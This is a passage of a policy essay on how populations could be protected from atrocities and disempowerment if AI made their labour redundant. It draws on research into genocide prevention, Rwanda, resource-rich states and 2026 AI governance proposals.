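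Sanctions have a poorer record. In a third study, published in 2017, Krain found no sign that they made genocides and politicides less severe. Dursun Peksen compared 95 countries between 1981 and 2000 and found more torture and political killing under sanctions. That may be partly because other countries impose sanctions on governments that are becoming more brutal. But sanctions can also impoverish the opposition while leaders keep their own supplies. A government that relied on income from AI would have even less reason to care if its people became poorer.

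How well prosecution deters atrocities depends heavily on who the suspects are. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, not states. Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that governments killed fewer civilians in civil wars after joining the ICC and when the court was actively investigating. The court also restrained some rebels, mainly those who wanted foreign governments to see them as legitimate. The UN's adviser on genocide, Chaloka Beyani, says in Global Issues' *Global atrocity risks rising, warns new UN adviser on genocide prevention* that other warlords publicly denounced the use of child soldiers after the court convicted Thomas Lubanga of using them in 2012. Public denunciations are easy to make and do not prove that the warlords stopped using child soldiers.

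The ICC has no police, so leaders seem to have little to fear from it until they lose control of their own police. In 2009 it issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president. Sudan responded the same day by expelling 13 foreign aid groups that were feeding and treating people in Darfur, and Bashir stayed in power for another ten years. By contrast, Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, after his family had fallen out with his successor.

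The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has reviewed the research on these and other tools and rates the strength of the evidence separately from the size of the effect. That is sensible because there have been few genocides and most of the studies examine the same ones.

### When the hope of rescue encourages revolt

Expecting intervention can also make people more willing to rebel. Suppose control of a country is worth 100 to a persecuted minority, which has a 20% chance of winning a rebellion and would suffer losses of 40. Rebelling is then worth 20 − 40 = −20, so the minority puts up with bad treatment. If outsiders are likely to protect civilians, the losses might fall to 10, and rebelling would be worth 10. If outsiders would also bomb the government's army and raise the chance of victory to 60%, rebelling would be worth 50. The government can still prevent a rebellion by making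 concessions, but it now has to offer much more. If it doubts that outsiders will come, it may offer too little to keep the peace.

Alan Kuperman argues that weak groups in Bosnia and Kosovo provoked stronger opponents partly because they expected the West to save them. Andrew Kydd and Scott Straus modelled this problem in *The Road to Hell?* (2013) and find that expected intervention deters governments from committing atrocities but can also encourage rebellion. In their model, the risk of encouraging rebellion is smaller if the outsiders care about protecting civilians and do not favour one side.

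This creates a dilemma, because Krain found that the interventions that work once killing has begun are those that take sides. In the formal model by Esteban and colleagues, rulers have the most reason to kill people whose work has lost its value but who could still win a war. A vague promise of foreign help might put a redundant population in that position.

### Why nobody rescued the Rwandans

About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were in Rwanda when the genocide began in April 1994. In January their commander, Roméo Dallaire, had reported that an informant had orders to register the Tutsis in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire wanted to seize the militia's weapons, but UN headquarters forbade it.

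Stanton, who worked at the US State Department that spring, says in *Looking Backward into The Future* that a Defense Department cable used the word genocide on 7 April, the first day of the killing, and that President Clinton later lied when he said he had not known. Dallaire asked for reinforcements, but two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut his force to 270. France and Belgium had meanwhile sent troops to evacuate foreigners, which shows that soldiers could reach Kigali quickly.

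Governments had reasons to stay away. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day of the genocide, and Belgium withdrew the rest. The United States had lost eighteen soldiers in a battle in Somalia six months before and had no important interests in Rwanda. Some officials also mistook the genocide for an ordinary civil war. Kuperman thinks that foreign leaders could not have been sure what was happening until about 20 April, though Stanton would dispute the date. Kuperman estimates that an American intervention ordered then would have saved about 125,000 people, roughly a quarter of the Tutsi victims. Even this low figure is a huge number of lives, and reinforcing Dallaire in January would not have required an airlift during the massacre.

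Stanton concludes that the political will to intervene in Rwanda was missing, and he thinks governments should act on a warning unless someone can show that the danger is not real. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much acting costs. If one warning in 20 is right, as with the Early Warning Project's yearly list, sending a $5 million team of mediators every time costs $100 million for each real case. That is easy to defend, but it is not easy to defend sending a $1 billion peacekeeping mission every time, which costs $20 billion for each real case.

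Better forecasts would not have saved Rwanda, because the killing had already started when governments decided to do nothing. *Data analytics to support early warning and early action* (Khan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 studies of forecasting methods and found none that documented a resulting change in policy. That is discouraging but not conclusive, because the review left out government and charity reports, the ones most likely to record such a change.

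### Prevention bodies in 2025 and 2026

Beyani became the UN's Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide in August 2025. His office alerts the Secretary-General first, then the Security Council, then the rest of the UN. The office works mostly in private, and Beyani admits that some states see it as threatening.

The United Nations' *Responsibility to protect* (2025), the Secretary-General's report for the twentieth anniversary of the 2005 promise, says that governments too often meet warnings with "indifference, denial or repression". In the 2026 report, the United Nations counts more than 120 armed conflicts in 2025 and reports that the number of peace operations is falling. The report's main recommendation is that each government voluntarily appoint an official or office to monitor the risk of atrocities at home. It also repeats a request, likewise voluntary, that the permanent members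 of the Security Council refrain from using their vetoes when there is a serious risk of atrocities.

The system is losing money and staff too. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would cut about a quarter of its peacekeepers in nine missions for lack of funds, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The United States had been unusually well organised to prevent atrocities, with a board of officials from across the government that President Obama set up in 2012. In 2025 it closed its aid agency, USAID, and the State Department bureau that had coordinated much of this work. It also imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the ICC. The system was therefore weaker at the end of 2026 than a decade earlier, despite the judgment against Myanmar.

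### If the dangerous government leads in AI

Outside intervention has worked badly against strong states. Nobody sent troops to stop Stalin's purges or the killings of China's Cultural Revolution, and nine governments now have nuclear weapons to deter invasion. A state with the most capable AI might be even harder to coerce, since it could have better weapons than any coalition and an economy that needed little from abroad.

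Sanctions might remain somewhat effective for a while. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print them. Even a country that leads in AI could find it hard to replace worn-out chips without foreign suppliers. But it could keep using the chips it had, and it would probably have stockpiled more if it expected a confrontation.

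Trials would also become harder. In its 2025 report, the United Nations warns that it can be difficult to determine who is responsible for deploying an AI-enabled weapon, which may encourage armies to use such weapons. Prosecutors could still charge whoever gave the order if there were a record of it and police willing to make an arrest.

### If every state is changing at once

Governments often intervene abroad because voters, churches, newspapers, or citizens with relatives in danger force them to. If automation had also weakened these groups, no one could make a government spend money on foreigners. A government that was cutting off its own redundant citizens would also be reluctant to condemn another for doing the same.

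States do sometimes object to faults they share, though. Around 1900, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium and private companies used murder and mutilation to force people in the Congo to collect rubber. Britain also had a large empire, but it published a damning report by its consul in 1904, and campaigners in Britain and America kept up the pressure until Belgium took the colony away from Leopold in 1908. Those campaigners depended on a free press and on politicians who needed votes.

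The change is also unlikely to reach every country at the same speed. States that automated later would still need their people, and might still have voters who cared about what was happening elsewhere. The prospects for outside help would be worst once nearly every government could do without its population.

Neglect is easier for outsiders to address than deliberate killing. An army that is starving a city wants to keep food out, but a government that has stopped paying to support people has less reason to refuse outside aid. At a dollar a day each, feeding ten million people would cost $3.65 billion a year. A rich automated economy could easily afford that, but the people would then depend on a foreign government that did not need them either.

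### If the dangerous actor is a company

International law deals mainly with states. A country cannot sue a company at the International Court of Justice, and the International Criminal Court can try a chief executive but not the company. The responsibility to protect also falls on governments, although the 2026 United Nations report notes that armed groups may work with private companies to obtain oil, minerals and timber.

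In one way a company is easier to deal with, because police in its home country can search its offices and courts there can freeze its money, without an invasion. This advantage disappears if the company controls its home government or works for it. The Allies did try German industrialists who had used slave labour, but only after defeating Germany, when the companies could no longer rely on any government to protect them.

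### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026, diplomats and politicians made three proposals for international agreement on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI's risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). France, five other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

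| | UN framework | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Risk management with independent oversight | Outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks, beneficial use |
| Position in early December 2026 | A request, with a target of one year | Signed, with no deadlines or common limits on risk | A plan for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 |
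| Would it bind the states that lead in AI? | Only if they agreed to it | No, the United States and China did not sign | Both are in the G20, but its declarations are not legally binding |
| Does it cover companies? | Undecided | Yes, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta | Probably through disclosure and checks |

None of these measures would let outsiders stop a government that was already using AI against its people. They would be useful earlier, while the leading states still have rivals of similar strength and something to gain from a bargain. At that stage, inspectors could monitor what an army is buying without having to defeat it.

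The Paris Call is the most useful of the three against a dangerous company because it already includes some of the most important ones, though a company planning something terrible could decide that outside testing was not "appropriate". The Manchester Compact has the best forum, because the G20 brings together the countries with most of the world's AI. The Compact's emphasis on human control would help if it kept many people in a position to refuse an order, but a dictator who personally commanded every armed drone would also satisfy it. To protect a population, the text would have to specify how many people must approve the use of force and to whom they answer. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have not even settled whether their rules will be binding.

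## Restraints within a society

Where foreign governments cannot or will not help, people's safety depends on what restrains their rulers at home. Researchers know much less about these restraints than about what drives rulers to kill. In *Retreating from the Brink*, Straus (2012) argued that a theory of genocide should also explain why leaders in similar crises often limit or stop the violence.

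### Five African crises

*Making and Unmaking Nations* compares Rwanda and Sudan, where governments responded to armed rebellion by committing genocide, with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where they did not.

| Country | Armed threat | Leaders' founding idea of the nation | Income that mass violence would have put at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1990–94 | Tutsi-led rebels from Uganda | A state for the Hutu majority | Coffee, tea and aid | Genocide |
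| Sudan, 2003–05 | Two rebel groups in Darfur | Arab and Muslim | Little, since the oil lay elsewhere | Genocide |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–11 | Rebels who held the north | Dialogue between ethnic groups | Cocoa | Massacres, with about 3,000 dead in 2010–11 |
| Mali, 1990s | Tuareg rebels | Many peoples who settle disputes by talking | Cotton and aid | Army killings, then a peace agreement |
| Senegal, since 1982 | Separatists in Casamance | Pluralism | Tourism, fishing, groundnuts and aid | A long, small war |

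Straus gives most weight to the founding ideas. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who ruled Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 to 1993, preached dialogue and welcomed migrants from neighbouring countries to work on the cocoa farms. His successors turned against the migrants, and when civil war broke out in 2002, *Le Monde* wrote of "the spectre of Rwanda". But Houphouët-Boigny's legacy made it hard for anyone to claim that the country belonged to one ethnic group. Rwanda's leaders had ruled in the name of the Hutu since independence, so they could present a Tutsi rebellion as an attack on the nation.

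Côte d'Ivoire's economy was also a restraint. The country grows about two-fifths of the world's cocoa, and a massacre of the people who farm it would have ruined the politicians who lived off the exports. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Fundamentals of Genocide and Mass Atrocity Prevention* (2016), a handbook that Straus wrote, suggests that governments have less to lose from mass violence if they depend on oil or minerals. Sudan's militias could burn villages in Darfur without interrupting oil production hundreds of kilometres away.

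Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. Côte d'Ivoire had an inclusive founding idea and a vulnerable economy, but it also had thousands of French and UN troops. The economic explanation fits Rwanda badly, because the country's main exports were crops that peasants grew by hand. Straus used these cases to build a theory rather than test one. The anthropologist Simon Turner, who reviewed *Making and Unmaking Nations*, admires the choice of cases but thinks Straus too often takes what politicians told him at face value. A president who avoided a massacre is likely to credit his own tolerance. Straus also studied presidents' speeches, which are better evidence when they date from before the crisis.

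Mali has become a weaker example of restraint since the book came out. In March 2022, under a military junta, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura, according to the UN human rights office. A national tradition of dialogue evidently does not guarantee that later governments will show restraint.

### Rwanda in 1963 and 1990

In *The Symptoms of an Explosive Situation*, the introduction to her book *On the Path to Genocide*, the historian Deborah Mayersen asks why an invasion of Rwanda by Tutsi refugees in 1990 led to genocide when a similar invasion in 1963 did not.

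On 20 December 1963, about 300 refugees crossed from Burundi into Rwanda with bows, arrows and home-made rifles. They overran a small army camp, gathered supporters, and came within a dozen miles of the capital before soldiers stopped them. The government executed 23 Tutsi leaders and sent officials to every prefecture to organise civilian defence forces. In Gikongoro, the prefect told people that the way to defend themselves was to kill the Tutsi, and they did. Two researchers who were in the country soon afterwards estimated that 10,000 to 14,000 people were killed, while the UN estimated 1,000 to 3,000. The killing had stopped by mid-January 1964.

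Mayersen concludes in *A Massive Rejection of the Tutsi as Fellow Nationals* that the government was too weak to carry out genocide. Its army had 1,000 men, too few trucks to move them all at once, and too few radios for each platoon to have one. I find this only half convincing, because her own evidence shows that the killers in Gikongoro were civilians with clubs and spears, who needed neither trucks nor radios.

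Her other explanation is stronger. Soldiers beat back the last of the December raids within about a week, so the panic subsided. The government's broadcasts warned of Tutsi "terrorists" but did not treat every Tutsi as one, and Tutsi still held nearly half the posts in the administration. The invaders of 1990 were trained soldiers from Uganda's army, and the war they began lasted almost four years, with pauses. That gave Hutu extremists time to enlarge the army, train militias and set up RTLM.

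Local restraint also worked better in 1963, when Catholic priests and local leaders in Kibungo prefecture kept people from panicking and prevented any killing there. In 1994 the prefect of Butare could only delay the massacres, because local leaders can rarely stop a government that is determined to kill.

Comparing Rwanda at two points in its history rules out explanations based on things that did not change, such as the old division between Hutu and Tutsi. But many things changed in the 27 years between them, including the strength of the invaders. A reviewer in The Jewish Independent questioned how far Mayersen's model applies beyond her own cases. Even the lower death toll estimates for 1963 meet the Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing, so the restraints she describes shortened a massacre but did not prevent it.

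### Leverage, and what remains without it

Strikes, tax evasion, desertion and boycotts restrain rulers only while rulers need people. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa farmers had this kind of leverage without organising. *The Symptoms of an Explosive Situation* summarises the work of the sociologist Leo Kuper, who thought that white South Africa's dependence on nonwhite labour helped to prevent genocide under apartheid, although it did not prevent apartheid itself.

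Other restraints can protect people even when they are not useful, including courts, constitutions, property spread among many owners, a shared identity, and habit. During the Second World War, Bulgaria refused to hand over to Germany about 48,000 Jews from within its pre-war borders, although it could have managed without their work. The political scientist Manus Midlarsky attributes this to Bulgaria not having lost territory or taken in embittered refugees. Citizenship probably mattered too, because Bulgaria had denied it to Jews in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia it occupied, and it deported more than 11,000 of them.

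If AI made people economically redundant, they would lose their leverage. Courts, constitutions and shared identity could survive but might weaken. A judge's order has force only if officials carry it out, and officials may obey judges partly because the government fears strikes or unrest. Nobody has measured how much the strength of courts depends on this leverage.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a way to rebuild people's leverage over AI companies. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and a journalist or scientist bargaining alone with an AI company gets very little. Vincent and colleagues want such people to form coalitions that negotiate over payment and permitted uses, and want governments to make clear that this does not break competition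 law. This could work for as long as AI companies need new information from people, but the coalitions would lose their leverage if AI systems learned to do their own research and reporting.

### States that can live without taxing their citizens' work

Resource states offer a partial test of the restraints that do not depend on usefulness.

Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund worth about $2 trillion, and its guideline is to spend around 3% of the fund a year, or about $11,000 per resident. Parliament could change the guideline by a simple majority but has mostly kept to it. Norway is a fairly easy test, however, since most Norwegians work, pay substantial taxes and can be conscripted.

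Alaska is a harder case because the state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has since relied mainly on oil and investment income. Its constitution protects the capital of its oil fund, but only an ordinary law provides for a yearly dividend to every resident. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half to reduce a budget deficit. Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut, ruling that the dividend needs the legislature's approval every year like other spending. Walker became unpopular and abandoned his campaign for re-election, but the larger dividend did not return permanently. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as the first payment in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

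Alaskans are in no danger, but they also have the protection of U.S. federal courts and an army that their governor does not command, so their safety is not evidence of what a fully independent state would do.

In **Kuwait**, how the state treats people depends more on whether they belong than on how useful they are. Citizens get free healthcare, subsidised housing and, for most of those who work, a government job. Migrants make up about two-thirds of the population and do most of the work in private companies, yet they generally cannot become citizens and may have to leave if they lose their jobs.

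The state can also take away belonging. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024. By May 2025, the government had stripped more than 37,000 people of their nationality, by AFP's count, most of them women who had gained it through marriage.

**South Sudan**'s government had never depended on ordinary people's taxes, and the country had no court or parliament strong enough to restrain it. At independence in 2011, about 98% of government revenue came from oil. Alex de Waal argues that President Salva Kiir used the money to buy the loyalty of rival commanders, and that the arrangement collapsed after a dispute with Sudan halted oil production in 2012. Civil war began in December 2013, when soldiers loyal to Kiir killed Nuer civilians in the capital. Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that the war had caused 383,000 deaths by April 2018, about half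 of them from violence.

### Institutions first, or money first?

South Sudan had oil before it had established political institutions. Norway, by contrast, had a constitution in 1814 and votes for women in 1913, more than half a century before it found oil. Alaska amended its constitution to create its Permanent Fund in 1976, the year before its main oil pipeline opened.

Kuwait's history is the closest case to what people fear from AI. Before oil, the ruling family relied on merchants for money, and in 1938 the merchants used this leverage to force the creation of an elected council. The political scientist Jill Crystal describes how oil freed the rulers from this dependence. The merchants mostly gave up their claim to a share in government, and the rulers let them grow rich. The merchants lived very comfortably after losing their leverage, but they were few, well connected, and cheap to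 satisfy compared with a whole population.

Larger studies give the idea some support. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found in 2006 that resource wealth slowed economic growth only where institutions were weak, though growth is a poor measure of safety. Venezuela is a reason not to rely on this idea too much. It was a democracy for 40 years while living largely on oil, until elected leaders began taking control of its courts in 1999.

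Like Norway when it found oil, the rich democracies would enter an AI transition with working courts and elections already in place, an advantage many other countries lack. But Norway's police, soldiers and officials kept their jobs after the oil came, so its institutions never had to survive without them.

### Who could take it back?

Most proposals for protecting people through an AI transition are meant to give them something that does not depend on their work. A useful way to judge each proposal is to ask who could revoke what it provides and what they would lose by doing so.

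| Proposal | Who could revoke it | Cost of revoking it |
|---|---|---|
| A public fund that owns AI companies | The legislature, or a ruler who controls the treasury | Lost votes, if elections are still fair |
| AI shares for every citizen | A government that changes property law; citizens who sell | Lawsuits and lost investment; nothing once people have sold |
| A constitutional right to an income | A large majority, or a ruler who suspends the constitution | A long campaign, or an open breach of the law |
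| Control of large AI systems spread among many holders | A government with emergency powers; companies that merge | A confrontation, if the other holders can resist |
| Human roles in policing, war and administration that the law requires | Whoever commands the machines that could replace them | Years of delay if the machines do not exist; very little if they do |

**Public or universal ownership** is easy to start, but people can easily lose it. Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, but many poor people immediately sold theirs for cash, and a small group gained control of the best companies. Shares that people could not sell would avoid this. So would a state fund, but it would put all the money within one government's reach.

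**A constitutional claim to income** would be stronger than Alaska's dividend because a governor could not halve it with a veto. In the United States, repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But Kuwait's emir suspended parts of a constitution in a single speech, so this protection depends on officials being willing to disobey an unconstitutional order. The guaranteed income should also rise with the cost of living.

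**Dispersed control** has failed before when only legal guarantees protected it. In July 1932, the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, which commanded the country's largest police force. The Prussian ministers went to court instead of resisting. The court ruled partly in their favour, but Papen kept control, and six months later the Nazis inherited it.

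Publishing models for anyone to use would be harder to reverse, because nobody can recall every copy. Vincent and colleagues doubt that it would spread power very far, since the best private models may stay ahead and people without capital can do less with a free model. Publishing a model would also let anyone remove its training to refuse harmful orders.

**Required human roles** differ from the other restraints because they would make people needed again by law. The law would also have to limit the machines, because a government that employed 50,000 police officers but kept as many robots in storage could dismiss the officers in a day. The main objection to keeping humans in the army is rivalry with other states, but this hardly applies to the police, who do not fight foreign armies. A country could therefore automate much of its defence and still require human officers for arrests and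 crowd control, provided the law also kept the army's machines out of policing.

### Those who would lose by sharing

Any of these guarantees could provoke the people who would have to pay for it. In the formal model by Esteban and colleagues, rulers who must share income by headcount gain if there are fewer people to share it with. Alaska had a mild version of this problem. Its first dividend law would have paid residents $50 for each year they had lived there since 1959, giving newcomers less than long-standing residents. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982.

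A better design would stop anyone from gaining when others are killed or excluded. Suppose a fund pays 30 a year to 100 people, or 0.3 each. If 40 die or lose their citizenship and the fund divides the same 30 among the other 60, each gets 0.5. If the fund instead locks away those 40 people's shares, the other 60 still get 0.3 each. This removes the incentive to exclude people quietly by changing the rules. It would not stop rulers strong enough to commit a massacre, because they could also seize the locked shares, unless someone abroad held the fund.

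The owners of AI companies might also fight the guarantee. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites turn to coups when democracy threatens to take more from them than a coup would cost. Suppose the owners earn 100 and a coup would cost them 30. They would accept a tax of 20 but not one of 50. If their income grew to 1,000 and a coup still cost 30, even a 5% tax would take 50 and be worth fighting, although people that rich might not care enough about the money to take the risk.

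A right to an income is safest if a coup remains hard to carry out, and human police and dispersed control are meant to keep it hard. Such a right is also easier to agree on early, while nobody knows who will own the most valuable systems and most people still have bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a full plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and these proposals do not provide one. Each proposal binds only one country, so that country's leaders could cite competition with other states as a respectable reason to repeal it.
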